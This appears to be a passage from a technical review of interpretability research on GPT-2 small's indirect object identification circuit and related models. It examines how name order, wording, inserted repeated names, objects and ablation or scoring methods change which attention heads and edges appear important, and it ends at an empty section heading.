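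A small difference in wording can separate two clusters in Pythia. In one template, two people are working at a place, and in the other they are commuting to it, so the commuting sentence contains "to" twice. Both circuits use head 4.5 to handle the repeated name. In the commuting sentence, this head also acts on the second "to", apparently marking it as the one that comes before a noun phrase, and its signal passes through head 6.5 to later heads. Most of the other signals match closely, often in the same heads, so separate clusters can have largely similar circuits.

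Gemma showed less agreement, even between two templates whose clusters overlapped. Head 5.0 received nearly the same signals in both templates, but the signals to heads 1.4 and 8.1 had little or no similarity from one template to the other.

### Head 9.9 in the two name orders

To find out what separates the two GPT-2 clusters, Franco and colleagues took the most typical circuit from each, the one with the smallest average distance to the rest of its cluster. They summed the signals arriving at each head and compared the totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

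Head 5.9, one of the induction heads in the published circuit, received nearly the same signals in both name orders. For head 9.9, a name mover, the similarity between orders was negative for signals at the destination and near zero for signals at the source. In a few cases, different heads played matching roles in the two orders. For example, the destination signals of head 3.2 in the BABA circuit closely resembled those of head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit. Each of these heads may matter mainly in one order, but nobody seems to have checked this by ablation.

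The typical BABA prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that a language model labelled as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, attends from the final "to" to "Jack" and writes a matching signal at "to". Because the two signals match, head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" and copies that name to the output. The signal at "Kelly" also responds to pairs other than people, and the texts that activate it most strongly include program code in which `y` follows `x` and a sentence about the proteins IRS-1 and IRS-2.

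This route cannot work for the typical ABBA prompt, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because the answer is the first item of the pair. The signals in this circuit have vaguer labels, one for a token that completes a structure or sequence and another for tokens in parallel structures that mirror something earlier. The two circuits share one route, in which five MLPs mark the answer as a proper noun and a matching signal at "to" helps draw the attention of the name movers.

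The opposed signals could come from a single mechanism. Wang and colleagues had already found that the S-inhibition heads signal which position to avoid, the first name in BABA prompts and the second in ABBA prompts. If one mechanism represented these positions as opposite values along the same direction, the similarity would also be negative. However, the clustering recorded only which directions each circuit used, not the sign of the signal, so a change of sign alone should not have produced two clean clusters. The clusters suggest that the routes to head 9.9 differ as well.

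The evidence for the "second item" account is weaker than the evidence for the clustering, because it comes from two prompts that also differ in their names and surface template. Language models wrote the labels, and one helped to reduce the circuits to readable diagrams. Franco and colleagues tested labels on a larger sample. They gave another model the texts that activated each signal most, mixed with random texts, and asked which ones the label fitted. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a label that fitted the top-activating texts significantly better than the random ones, compared with 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. A label that passes this test can still be imprecise, and the team treats the interpretations as suggestive.

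Head 9.9 moves the correct name to the output in both name orders. Its importance score could still differ between them, because other heads may compensate for its removal better in one order than in the other.

### The same task in four languages

Translation changes the wording much more than a new opening clause does. Franco and colleagues traced 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using four templates in both name orders. Their main model was mGPT, a multilingual model related to GPT.

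The circuits for all four languages used mostly the same heads and MLPs. They grouped first by name order, with prompts from different languages in the same cluster, and then by language within each name order, so some signals must be common to several languages and others specific to one. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits also used mostly the same components, but they grouped only by language, not by name order. As in the English test, whether ABBA and BABA prompts separated clearly depended on the model.

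Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others in mGPT, so the team tested whether related languages have more similar circuits. For each pair of languages, they matched prompts by template and name order, averaged the distance between the matched prompts' circuits, and compared this average with published measures of how far apart the languages are. In mGPT, the correlation was 0.83 for differences in syntax and 0.88 for distance in the language family tree. In Gemma, these correlations were 0.80 and 0.84, and four other measures, including differences in sound systems and geography, showed no significant correlation. Four languages give only six pairs, and the pairs share languages, so this is weak evidence about language in general. The finding that the same components carry partly different signals does not depend on these correlations.

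### Name order in earlier studies

Two years before the ACC++ results, Ge, Zhu and colleagues found a similar difference in GPT-2 small by another method, described in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They traced which features led to "Mary" in two versions of one IOI sentence that differed in the order of the first two names. The important heads were the same in both versions, but the features in the two circuits were completely different.

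When "Mary" came second, right after "and", it activated what Ge and colleagues called a consecutive-entity feature. The repeated "John" directed attention from the final "to" toward an entity of that kind, and the name movers copied "Mary". When "Mary" came first, it activated a center-entity feature instead, which seems to mark a likely main topic of the text. In this order, the repeated "John" suppressed attention to a consecutive entity, and the final "to" retrieved the center entity.

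This is close to the "second item" account, and the similarity is more convincing because the two teams used different techniques. However, Ge and colleagues traced single example sentences and call their reading of the features non-rigorous. In both studies' prompts, the second name always follows "and", so the results can't show whether the model marks the second member of a pair or simply the name after that word. Testing a sentence that introduces the two people separately could distinguish these explanations.

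Much smaller models also show effects of name order. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models without MLPs on three-name sequences in which one name appears twice. With six names in the vocabulary, there were 60 possible sequences, and a model with one layer and two heads solved all of them. On average, its first head attended to the first two names in either order. Its second head attended to the last name and to whichever of the first two was not repeated, so its average pattern changed with name order.

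The head can produce that average without finding the unrepeated name on each prompt. In a one-layer model, the final token's attention scores for the first two names depend only on those names and their positions. If the first two names are "John" and "Mary", the ratio of attention between them must be the same whether the third is "John" or "Mary". The average can still shift because attention weights sum to one across tokens. When the repeated name has the higher score, its last copy takes much of the attention, but when the unrepeated name has the higher score, it has no second copy to share attention with and gets a large weight. Averaged over all the names, the unrepeated one therefore gets more attention.

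Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which can respond to the order more directly. In the first layer, the third name attends more to the first or second name depending on the template, and the second layer uses the result. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries reduced accuracy by about 100 percentage points. These models learned only this task, so although they show that name order can change a head's attention in a very simple network, GPT-2 may solve the task differently.

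### Patching and ablation effects by template

None of these tracing studies tabulates ablation effects by template. There appears to be no published table of each IOI head's effect for each template, though a few studies come close.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, treated ABBA and BABA prompts as separate datasets. They used EAP-IG, which estimates patching effects, to find a circuit for each dataset, and kept the top 5% of edges. They then tested each circuit on the other dataset. They counted a failure only if the circuit was less faithful than that dataset's own circuit by more than the estimated noise. They did the same for other variants of IOI, including sentences with a third person and passive sentences.

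In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants transferred in both directions. ABBA and BABA were one of these pairs, so at least one of their circuits must have failed on the other name order. This failure is barely visible in the model's accuracy, which was 98.8% on ABBA and 99.6% on BABA. Across GPT-2 small and two larger models, from the Llama and Qwen families, 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways, 14 transferred one way and 4 did not transfer at all. The passive variant changes the task as well as the wording. In "John was given a drink by", the missing name is the giver, so the model is no longer identifying an indirect object.

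In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) directly ablated groups of heads drawn from GPT-2 small's 13 name mover, backup name mover and negative name mover heads. Erramilli replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with averages from the same template and tried to choose groups whose removal would lower the logit difference by exactly 1.0.

One procedure predicted each group's average effect and chose the group closest to the target. The chosen groups' average effects missed the target by only 0.29, but their effects on individual prompts missed it by 1.09 on average, which is worse than the miss of exactly 1.0 from ablating nothing. A second procedure predicted the miss on individual prompts instead and reduced it to 0.89. It did better than no ablation on six of the eight templates.

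The effect of removing these heads therefore varies widely between prompts, and the benefit of a chosen ablation differs between templates. Erramilli does not separate the variation due to wording from the variation due to names, and a group's effect cannot be divided among its heads if they compensate for one another. In an earlier round with eight new templates, GPT-2 small preferred the correct name on only 86.7% of prompts, and on 57.8% for the worst template, compared with at least 95.3% on every standard template. When the model barely does the task under a new wording, a small ablation effect could simply mean that the model had little preference for the correct name before the ablation.

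He and colleagues come closest to a complete table of measurements. They used 12 templates and 149 names, and paired prompts that differed only in which name was repeated. They replaced the outputs of chosen heads at the last token with those from the paired prompt, then recorded whether the model switched its answer. In each model, they tested every head, every pair of heads, and all 16,384 subsets of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects. They averaged their success rates across the templates. Calculating the rates separately for each template would show which heads keep their effect when the wording changes.

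## Changing, adding and repeating names

The tracing studies often compared prompts that differed in several ways at once. A controlled edit changes only one thing, such as a name, an object or the number of times a name occurs, so any change in the result must come from that edit.

### Separating the name from its position

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the S-inhibition heads could turn attention away from the subject with a token signal, which amounts to "avoid John", or with a position signal, which amounts to "avoid the second name". On ordinary IOI prompts both signals lead to the same answer. Wang and colleagues therefore built sentences in which the signals conflict, saved the S-inhibition heads' outputs on those sentences and inserted them into the run on the original one. They combined three edits:

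- New names in the same places, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", keep the position signal but make the token signal irrelevant.
- Swapping the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", keeps the token signal and reverses the position signal.
- Making "Mary" the repeated name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", reverses both.

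The logit differences for the six possible combinations were:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the token signal alone lowers the logit difference by 1.78, while reversing the position signal alone lowers it by 4.54, enough to make the model favor "John". Reversing both makes the name movers attend to the first "John" and copy it, and the model favors the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one.

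The formula given earlier, $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, fits this table with an average error of 7% of the baseline. But every measured value is 0.14 to 0.45 higher than the formula predicts, so the model seems to have a slight preference for the indirect object that does not depend on either signal. This fits the team's finding that a logit difference of 0.24 remained after they removed all four S-inhibition heads from the isolated circuit.

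The table also shows how much an importance score can depend on the replacement prompt, even when the test prompts stay the same. The joint importance of these four heads, measured as the drop from 3.55, is 1.10 when the replacement comes from a sentence with other names in the same order, 4.54 when it comes from one with the first two names swapped, and 6.71 when it comes from one that repeats the other name.

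If a researcher instead changes the names throughout the test prompt, the account predicts that the model will do equally well. With Alice and Tom in place of Mary and John, the heads should signal "Tom" instead of "John", and the position signal should stay the same. The order of the names should not affect the answer either, since both signals adapt to it, although GPT-2 small uses partly different circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts.

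Wang and colleagues also tested where the two signals come from. When they patched the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The earlier heads therefore supply the position, and the S-inhibition heads probably get the name from S2, the token they attend to most. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) simplifies this by describing the duplicate token heads as passing on both the position and the identity of the repeated name.

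### The word between the names

Wang and colleagues expected "position" here to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of the subject. They ruled out absolute position by patching from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the mentions, which left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 instead of 3.56). They did not vary the distance itself.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the output of GPT-2 small's attention layer 5, which contains three of the induction heads, into sparse autoencoder features and set each feature to zero in turn. Three of the features clearly lowered the average logit difference when zeroed. All three respond to a repeated name whose first mention came just before or just after the word "and". This suggested, more specifically, that the position signal records which side of "and" the name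 first appeared on.

They tested this idea without the autoencoder by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2. The replacements came from sentences with different names, extra text at the start and more text between the two mentions of the subject, but the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". On a scale where zero ablation of these outputs counts as 0% and the intact model as 100%, 93% of the logit difference remained. When the replacements instead came from the original sentences with only "and" changed to "alongside", 43% remained.

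A change that most readers would hardly notice therefore did more damage than three large changes together. The 93% is also evidence against the distance between the mentions being the main signal, because the extra text had changed that distance. The features are consistent with those of Ge and colleagues, whose consecutive-entity feature marks a name that follows "and".

This helps answer whether the model marks the second member of a pair or the name after a particular word, which the tracing studies could not show. "Mary alongside John" still introduces a pair, yet only 43% of the effect survived, so the word itself matters a great deal, though some of the signal must have another basis. The experiment replaced the output of whole attention layers, so it does not show how much head 5.5 or 6.9 depends on "and". The fifteen standard templates could not show this either, because they all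 join the names with "and".

### Particular names

In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024), the blogger ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on every BABA prompt that the original templates, names, places and objects allow, about 9 million in all. The model gave the subject a higher logit than the indirect object on 1.348% of them. These failures are exceptions to the standard account of the circuit, which treats names as interchangeable.

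Some names produced more of these failures than others. When the subject was Lisa and the indirect object was Katie, the mean logit difference was 0.018, with a standard deviation of 1.19, so the model must have chosen the wrong name on a large share of these prompts. With Lisa as the subject and any other indirect object, the mean was 1.82. The means were also low, between 0.20 and 0.28, when Lisa was paired with Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay.

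An average over random names almost completely hides such cases. A list of 100 names gives 9,900 ordered pairs of different names, so Lisa and Katie make up about 0.01% of the prompts. A head could be useless or harmful for this pair without visibly changing its importance score. The enumeration recorded only the model's output, so it does not show which heads are responsible. The problem with this pair may also be specific to the smallest model. GPT-2 medium failed on 0.044% of the same prompts and GPT-2 large on 0.064%, and ronakrm found no obvious pattern in the names, places or objects involved.

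*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) looks inside the model for the causes of such errors. The model preferred the subject on 640 of 60,000 IOI prompts. The experimenters split the prompts by name pair so that they could validate their findings on pairs not used in the search. They then searched all 144 heads at 25 kinds of token position for additions to the published circuit that would help it reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. They found that names matter at an early stage, where name-dependent outputs change the keys that later heads use to retrieve the right name. The object also matters, because it changes how the S-inhibition heads read their signal.

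This goes against the idea that a name is just a value that the circuit passes along. If the keys depend on the name, a name mover head can copy correctly and still fail on certain pairs of names because it attends to the wrong one.

### Objects

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* found that GPT-2 small's failure rate depended heavily on the object that changes hands, although nothing in the proposed circuit depends on that object. The audit used 300 prompts with eight objects, including "a drink", "a book" and "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Across five random seeds for generating the prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%. The four sentence templates mattered much less, with accuracy on each within 4 percentage points of the overall rate.

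The audit then looked for a cause among the sparse autoencoder features at layer 8. The feature most strongly associated with failure was automatically labeled as cryptographic keys, and it was almost inactive on prompts with any other object. Removing it did not help, and accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. This result does not support the explanation that the model failed because it mistook house keys for encryption keys. The feature was also the strongest correlate of failure with only one of the five seeds, although the effect of the word "keys" was stable.

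The 93.3% comes from generated text and doesn't show that the logit difference collapsed. The audit let the model generate three tokens and counted a success only if the first word was the correct name. A continuation such as "gave the keys to the" would count as a failure even if the model still rated "Mary" far above "John". The name movers might be working normally on these prompts even though the model outputs another word. Calculating the logit difference on the same 45 prompts would show whether it collapsed. The result also doesn't carry over directly to the usual IOI scores, because "keys" is not among the eight objects in the IOI dataset that circuit researchers commonly reuse ("ring", "kiss", "bone", "basketball", "computer", "necklace", "drink" and "snack").

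uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, used that dataset to look for the prompts on which the IOI circuit departs furthest from the full model. They ran the circuit with resample ablation of every connection outside it and compared its predictions with the full model's by KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_w p_M(w)\,\log\frac{p_M(w)}{p_C(w)},$$

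where $p_M(w)$ and $p_C(w)$ are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to the next word $w$. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. It becomes large when the circuit gives a low probability to a word that the model considers likely.

The main experiment paired each of 1,000 test prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, so the replacement could mention a different place and object from the test prompt. In a second experiment, the place and object always matched, as they had when researchers first found and tested the circuit.

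| KL divergence on IOI | Any replacement prompt | Same place and object |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 0.59 |
| Median | 5.12 | 0.42 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 2.49 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 8.83 |

Matching the replacement prompt's place and object to the original's cut the mean KL divergence to about a ninth of its unmatched value. This suggests that components outside the circuit use the object, since otherwise a replacement prompt with the wrong object would not increase the divergence. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so part of the increase comes from words other than the two names. In the worst cases with unmatched prompts, the circuit's top answer was usually "them".

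Even with matching prompts, the circuit failed the task on all ten of the worst prompts listed, giving the subject as its top answer where the full model gave the indirect object. In one of them, Brandon and Rachel have fun at a garden, and the circuit completed "Rachel gave a kiss to" with "Rachel". The sentences look ordinary. Four of the ten had "kiss" as the object, three had "necklace", and four had Rachel as the subject.

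uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. When they grouped all the prompts by object, "kiss" and "necklace" did have especially high divergences in the top percentiles. However, "basketball" appears four times among the ten worst unmatched prompts, as often as "kiss", and they found that other objects and some combinations of object and place do badly too. Romance is at most part of the explanation. A simpler possibility is that the object affects what kind of recipient is plausible. A bone could go to a dog, while a kiss more likely goes to a person, which gives the model an additional reason to expect a name.

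These failures show that some components outside the list of 26 heads matter on particular prompts, even if their average scores are small. Finding them requires searching the extremes. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that such a search needs 1,049 independent samples for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. Not every circuit fails this way. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a later year, the circuit's top answer matched the model's on each of the ten worst unmatched prompts.

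### A name that occurs in passing

A slightly larger edit repeats the indirect object's name in a phrase unrelated to the giving. An experiment posted on a forum in 2026 did this with place names. In "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", both names occur twice. The control sentence had "Cedar Park" instead. If the S-inhibition heads suppress every duplicated name, the extra "Mary" should lower the logit difference considerably.

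Across 128 matched pairs of prompts (8 templates with 16 pairs of names each), the logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average, and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The drop in logit difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.0024$), but its standard deviation across matched pairs was 0.84, more than three times the mean.

The standard deviation of 0.84 comes entirely from the choice of names and wording, because the model's logits for a given prompt are the same on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences. With this much spread, the mean drop of 0.23 describes many pairs poorly. If the drops followed a normal distribution, the extra "Mary" would have raised the logit difference in about 39% of the pairs and lowered it by more than 1 in about 18%.

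The standard error of the mean is $0.84/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.07, which puts the average effect roughly between 0.1 and 0.4. This range is for the average over these templates and names, and is little help in predicting the effect on the next prompt. It may also be too narrow, since the 128 pairs reuse the same templates and names and so are not fully independent. Because the design combined every template with every pair of names, averaging the drops by template and then by name pair would show which accounts for more of the spread.

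Attention patterns suggest why the mean effect was small. At the extra "Mary", the duplicate token heads put 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention on the first "Mary", compared with almost none in the control sentences. The S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". One of them did not change at all, while two moved a noticeable share of their attention to the extra "Mary". The name movers still attended mainly to the indirect object. The model can therefore detect a repeated name without suppressing it, at least when the repetition is part of a place name.

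"Cedar" is not a person's name, so the comparison with the control changes both whether the extra word is a name and whether it repeats an earlier one. A version with "Susan Park" would separate these two changes. The experiment also included no ablations, so the shifts in attention are only a possible cause of the drop.

### Repeating the indirect object in a sentence of its own

Wang and colleagues tried a more disruptive edit in their original study. They inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause that describes the giving. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about the subject.

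| Prompts | Logit difference | Mean probability of the indirect object | Prompts on which the model prefers the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence does no harm in itself; the second "Mary" reduces the logit difference by two thirds. This supports the idea that the model relies on detecting duplicates, which the team designed the edit to exploit. But a model that simply discarded every name occurring twice would have no answer left, whereas GPT-2 small still preferred the right name on more than three quarters of the prompts. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to both the second "Mary" and the second "John", and left the mechanism for later work.

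A 2024 study tested how well the circuit generalizes to two new sets of prompts. DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object twice, for example by adding "Mary was happy" right after the opening clause about the store, and TripleIO prompts mention it three times. The researchers measured the full model's logit difference, then ran the published circuit alone and divided its logit difference by the model's. The last column here multiplies that ratio by the model's logit difference to recover the circuit's own logit difference.

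| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit-to-model ratio | Circuit's logit difference (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.48 | 0.90 | 3.1 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 1.29 | 2.7 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 2.59 | 3.2 |

A ratio of 2.59 is a very poor match, even though the circuit does the task better than the full model. The last column shows that the mismatch arises because the extra mentions reduced the full model's logit difference by almost two thirds but hardly changed the circuit's, as if the circuit could not detect them.

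The two studies found effects of different sizes. A second mention of the indirect object left a logit difference of 1.23 in Wang and colleagues' test and 2.12 in the DoubleIO test, although the baselines were nearly the same. (The TripleIO value is also 1.23, but those prompts contain one more mention.) The wording of the added text is one likely reason. Wang and colleagues used five filler sentences, including "Mary was tired" and "Mary enjoyed being with a friend", while the DoubleIO example adds "Mary was happy" to the opening clause. Confirming this would require testing both kinds of filler with the same templates and names.

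The three ways of adding one "Mary", including the place-name experiment, gave average drops of 0.23, 1.36 and 2.32. In the two with larger drops, the added "Mary" is the subject of a verb, much like the second "John" in an ordinary IOI prompt. The S-inhibition heads may therefore be more likely to attend to it than to a "Mary" in the name of a park.

### S2 hacking

The circuit does well on DoubleIO prompts because of the way researchers isolate it. Wang and colleagues defined the circuit as a set of heads at particular token positions, which amounts to only 1.1% of all the combinations of head and position in the model. The duplicate token and induction heads belong to it only at S2, the second "John". Everywhere else, the procedure replaces their outputs with averages. On ordinary IOI prompts this does little harm, because S2 is the only place where a name repeats. On a DoubleIO prompt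 it removes something that the model uses:

1. In the full model, the duplicate token heads detect a repetition at the second "Mary" and another at the second "John".
2. The S-inhibition heads can then attend to both places from the final "to". Head 8.6 does so, splitting its attention between them.
3. The signal from the second "Mary" works against the correct answer, and the logit difference falls.
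4. When researchers isolate the circuit, the averages wipe out the duplicate signal at the second "Mary". The signal at the second "John" survives, because that position belongs to the circuit.
5. The S-inhibition heads now concentrate on "John" and suppress only him, so the name movers copy "Mary".

The study calls this S2 hacking. The averages remove exactly the evidence that would have led the circuit to the wrong answer, so the test procedure itself helps produce the right one. This is more serious than a badly chosen baseline, because the success looks like evidence that the circuit generalizes. The artifact shows up only when the circuit is compared with the full model. A researcher who checked only whether the circuit still gave "Mary" the higher score would have concluded that it handles repeated names well.

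S2 hacking depends on treating token positions separately. If the procedure kept a duplicate token head active at every position, the circuit would retain the signal at the second "Mary" and might do worse on the task but match the model better. Miller and colleagues found that ablation at specific positions gave the IOI circuit a median faithfulness well above 100%, which also suggests that treating positions separately can make a circuit look better than it is, even on ordinary prompts.

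### The same heads with a different effect

The researchers also searched for a circuit from scratch on the new prompts. They found all of the original heads again in both cases, and the connections between them overlapped with those of the original circuit by 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. GPT-2 small therefore uses the same important heads when the indirect object occurs more than once. Merullo and colleagues had found similar reuse of heads between tasks.

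This is good evidence about which heads take part and much weaker evidence about what they contribute. Path patching identifies a head if replacing its output changes the logit difference enough. An S-inhibition head that attends to the second "John" passes this test, and one that attends partly to the second "Mary" can too, because its output still affects where the name-mover heads attend. The list of heads does not record which token a head attended to or how much of its output favored the right answer.

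A head's net effect can be a poor guide to how active it is, as an invented example shows. Suppose that on an IOI prompt, head 8.6 puts all of its relevant attention on the second "John" and adds 1.2 to the logit difference. On a DoubleIO prompt, it splits this attention equally between the two repeated names. The half on "John" adds 0.6, and the half on "Mary" subtracts 0.5. The head's net effect is now only 0.1, although it is as active as before and still suppresses names that have already occurred. If it attended slightly more to "Mary", its effect would become negative, and ablating it would improve the model's answer. On a mixed set of prompts, some of these positive and negative effects would cancel.

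The label "S-inhibition head" is too specific in this setting. The S stands for the subject, but head 8.6 attends to a repeated name, which may not be the subject. In the fifteen standard templates, the subject is the only name that occurs twice, so attention to the subject cannot be distinguished from attention to a repeated name. However, in the forum experiment, the S-inhibition heads mostly ignored a repeated name when it was part of a place name.

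The circuit's behavior on the new prompts also depended on the order of the names, which the study traced to head 2.2. This previous token head writes to the token after S1, here "John". That token is "and" in "When John and Mary went to the store", but "went" in "When Mary and John went to the store". Since the position signal depends heavily on which side of "and" the repeated name stood, head 2.2 may carry different information in the two orders. Averaging this head's importance score over ABBA and BABA prompts would combine the two cases, even if the names, objects and number of mentions were the same.

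## Resampling and paraphrasing the prompts

Researchers can change a whole set of prompts by resampling, which keeps the templates and fills them with new names, places and objects, or by paraphrasing, which changes the templates themselves. A larger sample from the same templates reduces the variation from resampling but not the variation from wording, because it only makes the estimates for those templates more precise.

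Most studies that compare the two look at the edges of circuits and use gradient-based estimates, so their results bear on heads only indirectly.

### Bootstrapped, new and paraphrased datasets

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) measured how much the circuits found with EAP-IG vary. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" so that the second year is later than the first.

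The study changed the data in three ways. Bootstrapping draws prompts with replacement from one fixed dataset, so some prompts occur several times and about 37% are left out. The second method generates new datasets of the same kind, and the third paraphrases the prompts. After each change, the study repeated the circuit search and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

The average index was 0.561 for bootstrapping, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrasing. These averages cover different tests, because the team did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. Five combinations of model and task have results for all three methods:

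| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

On average, paraphrasing changed the circuits about as much as drawing new data did. Wu and colleagues cite this study as showing that paraphrases can produce dramatically different circuits, but its averages don't support that. The averages also don't rule out an effect of wording. If each paraphrased dataset mixed several wordings, every circuit would be an average over a similar mix, and the circuits would look alike even if each wording alone would produce a different one.

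The low overlap under bootstrapping is odd, since two bootstrap samples share many prompts. The likely cause is the fixed dataset, which seems to differ from the newly generated ones. For Llama Instruct on IOI, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 69% of prompts, both under bootstrapping and when Méloux and colleagues used the fixed dataset without resampling, but on only 22% with new datasets. The circuits from the fixed dataset also had only 3 to 12 edges, depending on the settings, so small differences lower their index sharply. If two seven-edge circuits differ in two edges each, their index is 5/9, or 0.56. The bootstrap column therefore probably overstates how much the choice of sample matters.

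### Conductance-based scoring

Some of the variation between samples may come from the scoring method. EAP-IG moves the input from the altered prompt to the original in $K$ small steps. Let $a^k$ be one of the numbers that an edge carries at step $k$, and $g^k$ the gradient of the performance measure with respect to it. EAP-IG scores this number as

$$\frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k,$$

which is its total change times the average gradient. Every step gets the same weight, even if the number hardly changed during some of them. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based EAP, or CEAP, which multiplies each gradient by the change during that step:

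$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right) g^k.$$

Both methods add up the scores of all the numbers on an edge. To show that they can rank edges differently, Wu and colleagues constructed a function with two branches whose outputs add up. In three steps, it works like this:

| Branch | Change at each step | Gradient at each step | True effect | EAP-IG score | CEAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
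| A | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 10/9 | 2/3 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Branch B has the larger effect, but EAP-IG ranks branch A first. Most of A's movement happens in the second step, when the gradient is zero and the movement doesn't affect the output. EAP-IG spreads that movement evenly over all three steps, so it counts toward A's score. CEAP always ranks the branches correctly when their outputs are added together. This guarantee is weaker in a transformer because later layers process the sum nonlinearly. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's.

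CEAP's circuits did vary less between samples. Wu and colleagues drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task, found a circuit for each subset and compared all six pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index. They repeated this for each template separately, on the same three tasks, in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. CEAP's indices were higher than EAP-IG's or about equal. A better scoring formula can therefore remove some of the variation that seems to come from the sample.

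### Different circuits for different templates

To study wording, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from several templates of one task and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt. They generally chose a circuit size with average unfaithfulness below 0.2, then compared every pair of circuits.

For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The same groups appeared in a comparison of how all the model's edges ranked for each prompt, so the split does not depend on the cutoff for including edges in a circuit.

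These templates differ in grammar as well as wording. The next verb should agree with the first noun in "The senators like to watch television shows and", but with the last noun in "The teachers the parent". GPT-2 may need different connections to use the grammatical number of the right noun.

Wu and colleagues swapped the circuits for these two prompts. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.126. They measured the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

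| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuit for the second prompt worked fairly well on the first, but the first prompt's circuit reversed the preference on the second. This is one selected pair, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often it does.

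The evidence for IOI is weaker. Wu and colleagues again found that the circuits depended on the template, but in GPT-2 small average unfaithfulness stayed above 0.2 even when the circuits included 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's total. If the circuits reproduce the model's behavior poorly, differences between them may not reflect differences in how the model works. ACC++, which traces signals in a different way, had separated the same model's IOI circuits by name order but not by surface wording.

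The greater-than "templates" all use the same sentence, "The [noun] lasted from the year 13xy to the year 13", and differ only in the tens digit of the starting year. The circuits for digits 1 to 9 formed a continuum without clear groups, so changing a number can gradually shift which edges are important even when the wording stays the same. Wu and colleagues use the three tasks to argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, but only subject-verb agreement provides strong evidence of separate circuits for different templates.

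### Models with fewer connections

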